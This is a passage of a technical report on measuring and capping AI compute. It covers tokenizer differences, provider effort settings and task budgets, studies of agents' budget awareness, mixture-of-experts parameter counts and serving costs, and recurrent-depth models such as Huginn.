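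A character cap wouldn't make languages equal, though. In *The Invisible Language Tax* (2026), French news text needed about 1.45 times as many tokens as the English original on Claude 5's tokenizer. The tokenizer used 1.23 times as many tokens per character for French. The French text was also 1.18 times as long, a disadvantage that would remain under a character cap.

Bytes, the units in which computers store text, are worse for some scripts. In the standard encoding, a plain Latin letter takes one byte and a letter in Devanagari, the script of Hindi and Marathi, takes three. OpenRouter's counter has a similar bias because it counts each Devanagari character as a full token. GPT-4's old tokenizer did roughly the same, so Marathi took five times as many tokens as English.

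A more serious difficulty is that much of what current models write is hidden. According to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, developers can't turn off this model's reasoning, and by default the reasoning text comes back as an empty field. The customer still pays for the hidden tokens but has no characters to count. Anthropic could report a character count too, but customers would have to take it on trust, as they do the token count. Images also have no characters, yet a screenshot that Willison submitted came to 4,744 tokens on Opus 4.7, which accepts higher resolutions than its predecessor, and 1,578 on the predecessor.

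Characters are also a poor measure of computation. *Compute Optimal Tokenization* (2026), a study of efficient model training, found that computation per byte falls as each token covers more text. Each token in the new Claude tokenizer covers less English text, so a cap of 160,000 characters would have allowed about 47,000 forward passes before the change and 64,000 after it. Chatzi and colleagues suspect that providers will be reluctant to charge by the character, because they pay for each pass and their profit would vary from one token to the next.

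## Thinking budgets, effort levels and task budgets in commercial models

AISI's software counts tokens from outside the model and ends the run at the cap. Customers can also set limits through a model provider's programming interface (API). But most of these settings only guide the model, and the one limit that providers enforce covers a single response, not a whole task.

### From token budgets to effort levels

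Anthropic's first control, available from Claude Sonnet 3.7 on, was a thinking budget. Developers set the number of tokens, at least 1,024, for the model's reasoning, which is the text it writes before the answer. In August 2025 Anthropic described this budget in one passage as the maximum that Claude was allowed to use and in another as a target. Anthropic's *Extended thinking*, the current guide to the setting, describes it only as a target. In a sample conversation there, the first two answers had budgets of 4,000 tokens and took 700 and 874 tokens including the reasoning, while the third had a budget of 8,000 and took 619.

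In November 2025 Anthropic added an effort setting to Claude Opus 4.5, with low, medium and high levels. The setting was meant to influence everything the model writes, including its tool calls (requests to run a program or fetch data), and developers could use it alongside the thinking budget. Claude Opus 4.6 added adaptive thinking, in which the model decides for each request whether to reason and how much. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, resells Claude, and its guide *Adaptive thinking* recommends adaptive thinking over a fixed budget because it "reliably drives better performance", but gives no figures.

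Claude Opus 4.7 and all later models reject any request that contains a thinking budget. In Anthropic's example of how to convert an old request, "high" effort replaces a 10,000-token budget. But "high" is just the default for the model in the example, and there is no rule for converting other token budgets to effort levels.

Google made the same change. Its Gemini 2.5 models take a thinking budget in tokens, from 128 to 32,768 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, though Google warns that the model may use more or less than the budget. With Gemini 3, Google introduced thinking levels. *New Gemini API updates for Gemini 3* (Basu Mallick and Schmid, 2025) explains that the model treats these levels as relative guidelines rather than strict token guarantees. Even at the lowest level, "minimal", the model may still reason.

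OpenAI's reasoning effort setting can take seven values: none, minimal, low, medium, high, xhigh (extra high) and max. The available values vary by model. GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, rejects "none". At any level, the models use fewer tokens on simple tasks than on complex ones. Recent models also have a separate "pro" mode, in which the model does more work for each answer and OpenAI bills the extra tokens at the ordinary rate. The mode and the effort level are independent, so "high effort" doesn't fully describe how a tester ran one of these models.

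### Why an effort level is a ranking

Effort levels rank the settings of a single model. Claude, for example, reasons less on the same problem at a lower level than at a higher one, but the level doesn't fix the number of tokens it uses. Anthropic's *Effort* describes the level as a "behavioral signal, not a strict token budget", and the top level, max, puts no constraint on token use.

A model can also use more tokens at a lower effort level than at a higher one when the tasks differ. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* includes a test run in which Claude Opus 5.5 answered three questions about the opening of *Pride and Prejudice*. At medium effort, it used 1,033 tokens for a question about the tone and 1,630 for one about the characters. At low effort, it used 1,468 tokens for a question about the setting, 42% more than for the question about the tone at medium effort.

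An effort level has no fixed size because the model learns during training how to respond to it. The provider's server writes the level into the prompt. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (Lamb, Golinski and colleagues, 2026) describes how the developers of Kimi K3, an open Chinese model, produced its levels. They trained a separate version of the model for each level, with a penalty for using too much, and then trained a single model to imitate all of them.

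A new round of training can therefore change what an effort level means. Anthropic warns that a given level doesn't produce the same amount of thinking on Claude Sonnet 5.5 as on Sonnet 5, and describes medium effort on Sonnet 5 as comparable to high effort on Sonnet 4.6. Opus 4.7 follows its effort levels more strictly than Opus 4.6 did, especially the lower ones. Models also differ in which part of the output changes with the setting. On Claude Fable 5.2, effort barely changes the length of the reply, so nearly all of the setting's effect must be on reasoning and tool calls.

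Leaving the effort setting out doesn't make models comparable either, because their defaults differ. Most Claude models default to high, but Opus 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 default to medium. Replacing Opus 5 with Opus 5.5 in a script that doesn't set the effort therefore lowers it by one level. OpenAI's older models also differ. According to Microsoft's *ReasoningEffort type*, GPT-5.1 defaults to no reasoning and its predecessors default to medium, while GPT-5 Pro offers only high. Google's *Gemini thinking* lists the default as high for Gemini 3.1 Pro, medium for Gemini 3.8 Flash and minimal for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite.

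Software between the customer and the provider can also change the level. Vercel runs a gateway similar to OpenRouter. When it translates its own effort setting for Gemini 3 models, it turns every level except "low" into "high", so a customer who asks for "medium" gets "high".

Testing two models "at high effort" doesn't give them equal budgets in tokens, FLOPs, time or dollars. The setting is still useful for measuring how one model's score rises with token use. A tester can run the model at each level and plot its score against the tokens it actually used, since providers report the number of reasoning tokens even when they hide the text.

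### How Claude's task budget counts

In 2026 Anthropic reintroduced a numeric budget, but for a different purpose. A task budget sets a number of tokens for everything Claude does in response to one user message, which may take many API requests. It covers reasoning, tool calls, tool results and the final answer. Anthropic's *Task budgets* gives the minimum as 20,000 tokens. The feature is still in beta and works with Opus 4.7 and most later models.

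The server shows Claude how many tokens remain by inserting a countdown into the conversation. The count falls as Claude writes and reads tool results. Claude is supposed to use it to prioritize its work and to finish with a summary of its findings before the tokens run out. Its reasoning also becomes shorter as the budget shrinks.

Anthropic illustrates the count with an agent that checks a program's code for security problems on a budget of 100,000 tokens. In the first request, the developer sends the task, and Claude reasons and issues a command. The developer's software runs the command and sends the whole conversation back with the result added. Claude then issues a second command and, after receiving the result, writes a report.

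| Request | Input sent | New tokens | Counted | Budget left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 5,000 of reasoning and tool call | 5,000 | 95,000 |
| 2 | 7,800 | 2,800 of tool result, 4,000 of reasoning and tool call | 6,800 | 88,200 |
| 3 | 13,000 | 1,200 of tool result, 6,000 of report | 7,200 | 81,000 |
| Total | 20,820 | | 19,000 | |

The developer's software sends Claude's first 5,000 output tokens back to it twice, but the budget counts them only once. This run would count as about 35,800 tokens (20,820 of input and 15,000 of output) under a cap that includes resent text, as Inspect's does by default, and as 15,000 under a cap on output alone.

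A new user message starts a new turn with a fresh budget, unless it contains a tool result. If the developer returns a tool result and adds "Also check the Dockerfile" in the same message, Claude does the extra work with what is left of the old budget.

The fresh budget isn't always full, because the countdown currently also subtracts any earlier turns still in the conversation. After the security check, a follow-up question with the same budget would start at about 81,000 tokens instead of 100,000. If Claude had stopped because it ran out of tokens, a message saying only "Continue." would presumably leave it with almost none, unless the developer raised the budget or removed old messages.

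If Anthropic's server summarizes a long conversation in the middle of a turn, the tokens already used still count toward the budget. But if the developer's own software replaces the old messages with a summary, the server has no record of them and would start again from the full budget, so the developer has to send the remaining budget with each later request. In Anthropic's example, an agent has used 45,000 of 128,000 tokens before its history is shortened, so the software reports 83,000 remaining.

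Anthropic calls the budget "a soft hint, not a hard cap" and says that Claude may occasionally exceed it, for instance when interrupting an action would do more harm than completing it. Anthropic doesn't say how often or by how much Claude exceeds the budget.

METR's warning about agents that are told their budget applies to every run with a countdown, because the countdown shows the model how many tokens remain. Claude may score higher with a task budget of 100,000 tokens than it would after 100,000 tokens of a run without a task budget.

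### What providers enforce

Anthropic does enforce max_tokens, the hard limit that developers set on a single response. Each request in a task gets the full allowance. Anthropic's sample code combines a task budget of 64,000 tokens with a max_tokens of 128,000, so a single response could reach twice the budget for the whole task before the server stopped it. Ten requests could produce 1.28 million tokens, and neither setting limits the number of requests.

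Anthropic suggests combining the two settings to get a hard cap on cost or delay. But it acknowledges, in its advice on controlling costs, that max_tokens doesn't limit total spending over a whole turn. The limit also doesn't count tool results, which the customer pays for as input. A developer who needs a hard cap on a task has to add up the tokens in their own software and stop sending requests at the limit, as Inspect does for testers.

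OpenAI and Google offer the same kind of limit, called max_output_tokens, which also covers hidden reasoning. If the model reaches it while still reasoning, the customer pays for those tokens and may get no answer. OpenAI advises developers who are starting out to reserve at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and output. Google says its servers enforce the cutoff without changing how the model allocates its thinking, so lowering the limit makes a truncated answer more likely but doesn't make the model reason more briefly.

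| Setting | Expressed as | Applies to | Enforced? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking budget (older Claude models, Gemini 2.5) | tokens | reasoning for one response | no |
| Effort or thinking level | a label | each response | no |
| Claude's task budget | tokens | all new text in a task, including tool results | no |
| max_tokens or max_output_tokens | tokens | reasoning and answer in one response | yes |

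None of the limits in the table is both enforced and applied to a whole task. The server could enforce such a limit by refusing further requests when the count it already keeps for Claude's countdown reaches zero. But stopping an agent partway through changing a customer's files could leave them in a worse state than before, and the advisory design avoids this kind of disruption.

An advisory budget also can't prevent a user from accessing a dangerous ability, because the user sets the budget and can raise it in the next request. The provider would have to set and enforce a limit for that purpose.

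### Whether models can predict their own spending

To finish within its budget, an agent needs to know how much is left and how much the rest of the task will take. A countdown supplies the first figure, but the agent has to estimate the second. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well five models make this estimate: Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.2 Instant and the open model Qwen3-235B. Each model worked on Sokoban puzzles (pushing boxes around a grid), questions that take several searches to answer, repairs to real software, and managing a simulated warehouse with limited money, time and storage space.

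The researchers first let each model work without any limit and recorded what it used at every turn. After the run, for each turn except the last, they showed the model the recorded work up to that point and the amount already used. They asked it either to give a range for how much more it would need or to declare the task impossible. Asking after the run kept the tokens used for estimating out of the amount being estimated. A task counted as possible if the recorded run had succeeded within a set limit, such as 2,500 tokens for a Sokoban puzzle.

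The ranges were inaccurate. On successful runs, Gemini had the best result of any model on any kind of task, with 50.2% of its ranges containing the true figure on the warehouse tasks. The models that solved the most tasks were not always the best at estimating. Opus had the highest success rate on the search questions, 75.8%, but only 23.1% of its ranges contained the true figure, compared with 36.5% of Sonnet's.

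Lin and colleagues report a correlation of about 0.35 between success and budget awareness, but in one passage they base awareness on the ranges and in another on the judgements of whether a task was possible. They give success rates for 15 of the 20 combinations of model and task (none for the warehouse), and across those 15 the correlation is about 0.45 on either measure. It depends entirely on Qwen3-235B, which did badly at both the tasks and the estimates. Among the other four models, the correlation is zero or slightly negative. Those twelve data points are too few for a precise figure, but they don't suggest that better agents are better at estimating their own resource use.

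In all 20 combinations, the models guessed too low more often than too high. They were also slow to recognize failure. On runs that eventually failed, they still called the task possible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget, and that share fell sharply only in the last fifth of the run. An agent that makes these mistakes with a countdown in view would tend to start work it can't finish.

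Even so, the estimates could save money. Lin and colleagues calculated that stopping each run the first time the model rated its task impossible would have saved 28–64% of the tokens spent on failed runs, depending on the model. It would also have lowered the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. GPT-5.2 Instant would have saved the most, but it also most often rated tasks impossible in runs that went on to succeed.

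Training improved the yes-or-no judgement much more than the ranges. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, at first judged correctly whether a Sokoban puzzle was possible only 25.5% of the time, but after training on examples it was right about 90% of the time. The share of its ranges that contained the true cost rose from 10.5% to 47% after further training.

BAGEN measures how well models forecast, not how well they stay within a limit, because they weren't working to one during the recorded runs. A model that forecasts badly could still stop when its countdown reaches zero.

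### Training agents to keep to a budget

In a study at Apple, Lamb and colleagues tested directly whether models stay within a stated budget, using the 4-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3.5, an open model. The two main test environments were AppWorld, where an agent writes short Python programs to carry out requests in simulated apps, and BabyAI, where it follows instructions in a grid world presented as text. The prompt gave the total budget and the amount remaining at every turn. The budget on AppWorld could be in turns, calls to the apps or tokens written by the model, while on BabyAI it was always in turns. To measure how well the agents kept to the budget, the researchers let them continue after they exceeded it.

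Before any further training, the larger model stayed within its token budget in fewer than half of its AppWorld runs, even when told the budget, and whether the budget was tight or generous. With a budget of 36 turns, the larger model solved the task within the limit in 37% of runs and the smaller model did so in 19%.

The researchers then trained the models by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behavior that earns a reward. When the reward depended only on solving the task, the agents solved more tasks but still often exceeded their budgets, even though the prompt stated them. The researchers also tried ten rewards that took the budget into account. With the better ones, the agents stayed within budget more often and solved a larger share of tasks within it. These gains held on AppWorld for budget sizes the agents hadn't seen in training, and on ASTRA, a set of personal-assistant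 tasks they hadn't trained on.

The agent's success rate within budget depended on how training handled overspending. The simplest method stopped each training run at the limit. Averaged over all budgets, its success rate was 7.6 percentage points below that of the best method for each budget. Letting runs continue past the limit but giving them no reward reduced this gap to 3.3 points. Lamb and colleagues point out that a run stopped at the limit contains no overspending for training to discourage. A penalty based on both how often the agent overspent and by how much gave the smallest gap, 2.9 points.

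A fixed penalty of −1 for exceeding the budget by any amount was generally the most reliable way to keep agents within budget, but its gap was 6.0 points, perhaps because the agents became too cautious near the limit. No method kept agents within budget in every setting, so a developer who can't allow any overrun still needs a hard cap.

These results come from small models, and providers may already train their commercial models with similar penalties. Still, the results suggest that how well a countdown works depends on how well the model was trained to follow it, and that a model that stays within its budget on one kind of task needs to be tested again on another.

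Agents trained to save turns also learned to make more app calls in each one. The prompt advised all agents to combine calls, but those trained only to solve tasks made about one call per turn. Agents trained under three of the budget-aware rewards made 1.5 to 1.6 calls per turn with a budget of 32 turns, and about 1.9 with a budget of 10. Combining calls is a sensible way to save turns, but it meant that the tighter budget reduced calls by less than it reduced turns. A tester who measured computation in turns would therefore overestimate the agents' savings.

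## Mixture-of-experts models: active and total parameters

The rule of two FLOPs per parameter for each token applies only to dense models. Many current models use only a few percent of their parameters for each token. The number used for one token is the active parameter count, and the number in the whole model is the total count. In one current model the total is 35 times the active count, so a tester who converts tokens into FLOPs has to know which count to use.

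### How routing works

Each layer of a language model has an attention part and a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. A mixture-of-experts model replaces the feed-forward network with many smaller ones, called experts. For each token, a small component called the router scores every expert. The layer runs only the few highest-scoring experts and adds up their outputs, weighted by those scores. Every such layer has its own router, so a token gets a new selection of experts at each one.

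An uncorrected router tends to send most tokens to a few experts, which leaves the others nearly useless. Developers counteract this during training. For example, DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, gives each expert a correction that changes how readily the router selects it, and adjusts that correction after every training step based on how many tokens the expert received. In the first three layers of the models described in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a fixed function of the token's identity selects the experts instead.

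Experts that the router doesn't select for a token do no arithmetic for it, so a sparse model's FLOPs per token depend on its active parameters. But the router chooses experts only when the token reaches the layer, and the next token may need different ones. Operators therefore normally keep all the experts in the chips' memory, so the memory a model needs depends on its total parameters.

### Two counts for one model

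DeepSeek's report on a current open-weight model, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), lists 552 billion total parameters in the main network. The model uses 16 billion of them for each token it generates and 8 billion for each prompt token. Each of its 40 layers has 384 experts, six of which run for any one token, and a shared expert that runs for every token. Based on the dimensions in the report, the experts hold about 545 billion of the parameters.

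V4.1-Flash therefore needs about 3.2 × 10¹⁰ FLOPs to generate a token, not counting attention. Llama 3 70B needs more than four times as many, although it has an eighth of the parameters. But V4.1-Flash needs more memory. At one byte per weight, it takes up 552 gigabytes, which fills seven H100s before the operator stores any KV cache, while a dense model with 16 billion parameters would fit on one.

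A fairer comparison would use a dense model of similar ability, and the clearest example is an old one. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), Mixtral 8x7B matched the quality of the dense Llama 2 70B. Mixtral has 47 billion parameters but only 13 billion are active, so it used less than a fifth of the FLOPs per token.

For newer models, the size of an equally good dense model has to be estimated. Adhinarayanan and Jayasena (2026), in *The qs Inequality*, do this from published training results. With equal training computation, a sparse model with 1.3 billion active parameters reached a loss (a measure of prediction error) of 2.12, while a dense model with 1.3 billion parameters reached 2.34. The loss of dense models falls roughly as the parameter count to the power −0.076, so a dense model would have to be

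(2.34 ÷ 2.12)^(1/0.076) ≈ 3.7

times as large to match the sparse one. A pair of models with 350 million active parameters gives a factor of 5.3, and Adhinarayanan and Jayasena settle on 5. By that factor, the dense equivalent of V4.1-Flash would have 80 billion parameters and need 1.6 × 10¹¹ FLOPs to write a token. This is a rough figure, because both pairs are tiny by current standards and a 1% change in the ratio of losses changes the factor by about 14%.

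The last column of the table gives the scores of DeepSeek's base models on SimpleQA Verified, a set of short factual questions. These scores are some evidence of what the inactive parameters contribute.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | FLOPs per written token | Factual questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 2.6 × 10¹⁰ | 30.1% |
| V4.1-Flash | 552 billion | 8 billion reading, 16 billion writing | 3.2 × 10¹⁰ | 42.3% |
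| V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 9.8 × 10¹⁰ | 55.2% |

V4.1-Flash roughly equals V4-Pro on most of the coding and mathematics tests with a third of the FLOPs per generated token, but it recalls fewer facts. Its recall is 12 points higher than V4-Flash's, with an increase of less than 25% in FLOPs per generated token. Better training data probably explains part of this improvement. The 196 billion parameters that V4.1-Flash keeps in lookup tables for short sequences of tokens may also explain part of it. DeepSeek doesn't include these in the model's total of 552 billion parameters, which would be 748 billion with them.

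The active count also depends on whether it includes the input embedding, the table that turns each token into a list of numbers. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes a model with 31.75 billion parameters, of which 3.31 billion are active without the input embedding and 3.75 billion with it. Looking up a row in the table takes no multiplication, so the smaller count is better for estimating FLOPs. Under a FLOP cap, using it would allow 13% more tokens than using the larger count.

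The difference is larger in small models. *How Sparse Probability Maps Shape Mixture-of-Experts Routing* (2026) lists 302 million active parameters for one of its models, including an input table of about 98 million. Doubling the listed figure would overstate the arithmetic done with the weights by nearly half. The paper warns that a dense model and a sparse one with equal active counts may not use equal FLOPs.

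Neither the active nor the total parameter count reflects how much compute attention needs as the context grows. V4-Pro has more active parameters than its predecessor, V3.2, but with a million tokens of context it needs only 27% as many FLOPs per token because its attention takes less compute.

### How many experts a batch reads

In a dense model, one fetch of the weights serves every request in the batch. In a sparse model, different requests choose different experts, and the chips have to fetch every expert that at least one token has chosen. Suppose a layer has *n* experts, each token uses *k* of them, and all experts are equally popular. A token then skips any given expert with probability 1 − *k*/*n*, and all *b* tokens in a batch skip it with probability (1 − *k*/*n*)^*b*. The expected number of experts the chips read is

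*n* × (1 − (1 − *k*/*n*)^*b*).

The table applies this to a layer with 256 experts, of which each token uses eight.

| Requests in the batch | Experts run per token | Different experts read | Experts read per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 32 | 8 | 163 | 5.1 |
| 128 | 8 | 252 | 2.0 |

The FLOPs per token are the same in every row because each token goes through eight experts, but memory traffic grows with the batch. With 32 requests, the chips read about 20 times as many experts in each step as with one, so each user waits longer for the next token. Going from 32 requests to 128 increases the number of experts read by only about half, because a batch of 32 already uses most of them.

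The amount of weight data read per token falls slowly as the batch grows. At 32 requests, it is still 64% of what a single request needs, compared with 3% in a dense model. The batch also has to be much larger before arithmetic takes as long as reading the weights. On an H100, that threshold is about 300 requests for a dense model, but about 9,600 here because each expert processes only one token in 32.

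Oncescu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Opportunistic Expert Activation*, confirmed the link between delay and the number of different experts by running Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model with 128 experts per layer and eight active, on a single H100 with up to 16 requests at once. The time an expert layer took rose almost linearly with the number of different experts it read (R² above 0.99, where 1 is a perfect fit). Their averages imply a fixed 34 microseconds plus about 2.9 for each expert. The time per expert is close to the 2.8 microseconds or so that an H100, given its memory bandwidth, needs to fetch an expert's 4.7 million weights (9.4 megabytes).

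The formula predicts 82 different experts for a batch of 16, but Oncescu and colleagues observed an average of 49. Some batches contained fewer than 16 requests. The requests in each run also came from a single benchmark, and similar texts tend to use the same experts. The formula is therefore likely to overestimate how many experts must be read when customers send similar requests.

Oncescu and colleagues then changed the routing to read fewer experts. The router kept each token's three highest-scoring experts and chose the other five from those already selected for other tokens in the batch. This cut the average number of experts read from 49 to 25 and the time in the expert layers by 39%, with little change in benchmark scores. The FLOPs hardly changed because each token still went through about eight experts.

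*BASE* (Abbasi, Shi and Kolouri, 2026) set a fixed limit on the number of different experts per layer. On three models, decode time was again almost exactly linear in that limit. With a limit of 16 experts and a batch of 16 requests, Qwen3-30B-A3B generated 1,350 tokens a second instead of 845, and its average score on eight benchmarks stayed at 82.5.

They also tested whether the arithmetic itself took noticeable time. When a token's preferred expert was unavailable, the software either left the place empty or filled it with an expert already loaded for another request. Throughput was 1,473 tokens a second with empty places and 1,479 with filled ones, so the extra FLOPs added no measurable time.

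A sparse model's speed thus depends partly on what other customers are asking. Two runs of the same prompt can use the same number of tokens and FLOPs but take different amounts of time. Only the operator can see how many experts each batch used.

### When sparse models lose their advantage in serving

Adhinarayanan and Jayasena, who work at the chipmaker AMD, argue that sparse models are often more expensive to serve than equally good dense ones. In their notation, *s* is the share of experts that each token uses and *q* is the factor of about 5 from the comparison of losses. The feed-forward weights of an equally good dense model then amount to *qs* times those of the sparse model. In a large batch the chips read all the weights of either model, so the sparse model moves more data per token whenever

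*qs* < 1.

This condition means only that the equally good dense model has fewer parameters than the sparse model has in total, which is nearly always true. Adhinarayanan and Jayasena estimate that the product is between 0.0015 and 0.19 for five older sparse models.

How much the condition matters depends on the batch size. DeepSeek-V3 uses eight of 256 experts, so *qs* is 5 ÷ 32, or 0.16. With a single request, the sparse model reads 3% of its expert weights, a fifth of what the dense model reads. By the expert-read formula, the sparse model reads more than the dense one once the batch reaches six requests. It reads about four times as much at 32 requests and about six times as much at 128.

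Idle experts also take up memory that could otherwise hold KV caches, so fewer requests fit in a batch and each weight fetch serves fewer tokens.

To estimate the combined effect, Adhinarayanan and Jayasena calculated the throughput of DeepSeek-V3 and an equally good dense model on 64 chips, with batches as large as memory allowed. The dense model produced 2.1 times as many tokens as DeepSeek-V3 with a context of 1,000 tokens, 5.3 times as many at 16,000 and 4.5 times as many at 128,000. Their throughput was equal at about 16 million tokens, where only one request fits in memory. For Switch-C, an older model with 2,048 experts per layer, the weights left too little memory for even one request with 128,000 tokens of context.

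These figures are calculated rather than measured, and some of the assumptions favour dense models. In the calculation, the sparse model's arithmetic at short contexts takes a tenth as long as the dense model's, but the chips spend most of their time sending tokens to experts on other chips. Without that delay, the sparse model would be about three times as fast as the dense one. *DeepSeek-V4* describes software that fully overlaps this communication with computation, so the calculation may overstate the delay.

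The dense models in the comparison may also be too small. Adhinarayanan and Jayasena assume that the share of parameters used equals the share of experts used, which ignores attention and other parts that run for every token. For Qwen3-235B, this gives a dense equivalent of 73 billion parameters. The model uses 22 billion parameters per token, so multiplying by 5 gives 110 billion. A larger dense model would reduce the 4.4-fold advantage they calculate for this case, but probably not eliminate it.

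The rule also fails to predict one of the paper's own results. Grok-1 uses two of eight experts, so *qs* is 1.25 and the sparse model should have the advantage in memory traffic, but in the calculation, the dense model is still 1.6 times as fast.

Newer designs also weaken the argument about long contexts. The main KV cache of V4.1-Flash takes 890 bytes per token, or 89 megabytes for a context of 100,000 tokens. Mistral Large 2, the dense model in the earlier example, needed 36 gigabytes for the same context. The smaller cache lets an operator fit many more long requests in one batch. DeepSeek attributes the model's low latency and serving cost to its small number of active parameters.

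Sparse models should do well when a person runs them on their own computer, because the batch size is one. *Does Mixture-of-Experts Actually Help Inference on Consumer and Edge Hardware?* (Alfarizy, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with OLMoE, which has 6.9 billion parameters, 1.3 billion of them active. On a laptop, OLMoE generated 114.5 tokens a second, compared with 127.4 for Llama-3.2-1B and 59.9 for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma-2-2B, both dense models. On a small Nvidia board, the three models generated 22.9, 33.4 and 15.4 tokens a second, respectively. OLMoE also filled the board's 8 gigabytes of memory and used 2.1 times as much energy per token there as the Llama model.

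In Alfarizy and colleagues' measurements, OLMoE ran about one and a half times as fast on the board as Gemma-2-2B, despite having more than three times as many parameters. This doesn't support their conclusion that cost on such boards follows total parameters. At a batch size of one, OLMoE's speed was much closer to what you would expect from its active parameter count, while its memory use followed the total.

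### Active counts that vary

Some models don't have a single active parameter count. In V4.1-Flash, the count depends on whether the model is processing the prompt or generating output. Most prompt tokens pass through only the lower 20 layers. The upper 20 layers get most of the stored keys and values they need from the output of layer 20, so all but the last 128 prompt tokens can skip those layers. Suppose an agent processes 90,000 new prompt tokens and generates 10,000. Using 8 billion active parameters for the prompt and 16 billion for the output gives 1.8 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs before attention. Using 16 billion for both gives 3.2 × 10¹⁵, an overestimate of about 80%.

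Other designs let the number of experts vary from token to token. Oncescu and colleagues describe a 2024 routing method that adds experts in order of score until their combined score reaches a threshold. A token may use only one expert when the router scores it far above the rest, and several when the scores are closer. In another method, the experts choose their tokens, so some tokens get more experts than others. The sparse probability maps in the routing paper can give a selected expert a weight of zero, but the published active count still includes that expert.

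If Qwen3-30B-A3B used between four and 12 experts per token instead of always eight, its active parameter count would range from about 2.1 billion to 3.9 billion. A tester who multiplied the token count by a published average of active parameters would undercount the FLOPs on tasks whose tokens needed more experts than usual, possibly the harder ones. An exact count would require the operator to record the router's choices.

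### What each count would reward

A FLOP cap allows far more tokens if the tester counts a model's active parameters rather than its total parameters. The 10,000-token answer from Llama 3 70B took 1.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs. Under a cap of that size, V4.1-Flash could write about 43,800 tokens counting active parameters, but only about 1,270 counting total parameters.

The active parameter count is the right one for limiting arithmetic, provided the tester adds attention and uses separate figures for reading and writing. It undercounts the other resources a sparse model uses: memory for idle experts, traffic when a batch uses many of them, and communication between the chips that hold them. A model with a low active count can therefore still occupy several chips.

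The total parameter count helps determine how many chips a model needs. Using it to measure arithmetic would overstate V4.1-Flash's work per generated token by a factor of about 35. It would also overstate memory traffic when batches are small, because the chips then read only a small share of the experts. Outsiders can calculate both the active and total counts of open-weight models from the published weights.

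A cap based on active parameters would encourage developers to make models sparser, since adding experts without using more of them per token barely changes the active count. DeepSeek raised the number of experts per layer from 256 in V4-Flash to 384 in V4.1-Flash but still used six per token. A cap meant to limit what models can do would miss any ability gained by adding experts this way, including the extra factual knowledge that more total parameters seem to bring.

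A cap based on total parameters would favour dense models, which use every parameter on every token. It would also encourage developers to reuse weights. *Tying the Loop* (2026) proposes sharing experts between layers, which reduces the number of distinct parameters without reducing the computation per token. Looped models go further and run whole layers repeatedly, so even an accurate count of their active parameters doesn't determine the computation per token.

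## Recurrent-depth models, which compute more per token

A recurrent-depth model, or looped model, runs each token through some of its layers several times before producing the next token. Every pass uses the same weights, so extra loops add arithmetic without adding parameters or tokens, and a token cap doesn't account for them.

### Huginn's fixed layers and repeated block

*Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025) describes Huginn, a looped language model the team released in February 2025. It has 3.5 billion parameters but only eight distinct layers. Two opening layers convert each token into a list of numbers. A block of four layers then repeatedly updates a second list, the hidden state, which starts random. On each loop, the block computes a new hidden state from the current one and the opening layers' output. After the last loop,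 two closing layers turn the hidden state into probabilities for the next token.

During training, the researchers varied the number of loops at random around an average of about 32. The model therefore works at many loop counts, and whoever runs it can choose the number for each request.

A model's depth is the number of layers a token passes through in sequence. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) gives it as the fixed layers plus the loops times the looped layers, which for Huginn at 32 loops is 4 + 32 × 4 = 132. The arithmetic follows the same pattern:

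FLOPs per token ≈ 2 × (fixed parameters + loops × looped parameters).

Huginn has about 1.5 billion parameters in its opening and closing layers, 1.5 billion in the block and 0.5 billion in its embedding table. The table counts as fixed here because the model also uses it to score possible next tokens, which takes multiplications. At 32 loops, the formula gives 2 × (2.0 + 32 × 1.5) billion, or 10¹¹ FLOPs per token. A dense model with 50 billion parameters would need the same number, which agrees with the equivalent Geiping and colleagues give.

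The table gives the formula's results at five loop counts, along with Huginn's scores on three benchmarks. ARC-Easy and SciQ are sets of science questions, and MMLU is a set of exam questions in many subjects. Guessing scores 25% on MMLU.

| Loops | Depth in layers | FLOPs per token | Dense model with equal arithmetic | ARC-Easy | SciQ | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0.7 × 10¹⁰ | 3.5 billion | 34.9% | 47.1% | 23.6% |
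| 4 | 20 | 1.6 × 10¹⁰ | 8 billion | 57.2% | 84.8% | 23.3% |
| 8 | 36 | 2.8 × 10¹⁰ | 14 billion | 66.1% | 91.5% | 24.9% |
| 16 | 68 | 5.2 × 10¹⁰ | 26 billion | 68.4% | 93.6% | 29.2% |
| 32 | 132 | 10 × 10¹⁰ | 50 billion | 69.9% | 93.5% | 31.4% |

Writing 10,000 tokens takes 7 × 10¹³ FLOPs with one loop and 10¹⁵ with 32, about 14 times as many. Increasing the number of loops from one to 32 raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from zero to 34.8%.

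The one-loop scores exaggerate the benefit, because Huginn was rarely trained with so few loops. For a fairer baseline, the researchers trained a second model that always made a single pass through the block. After 180 billion training tokens, this model scored 46.4% on ARC-Easy and 1.8% on GSM8K, while the looped model at the same stage scored 53.6% and 9.0%. The two had the same number of parameters and the same training text, but the looped model did about 14 times as much arithmetic per answer token.

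The 50-billion figure measures computation, not ability. OLMo-2 7B, a dense model, scored 61.9% on GSM8K with a seventh of Huginn's FLOPs per token, helped by training data that was five times as large and better selected.

The formula leaves out attention, which also runs again on every loop. By Erdil's attention formula, Huginn uses about 2.8 million FLOPs per token of context at 32 loops. That is slightly more than Llama 3 70B uses, though Llama has 20 times the parameters.

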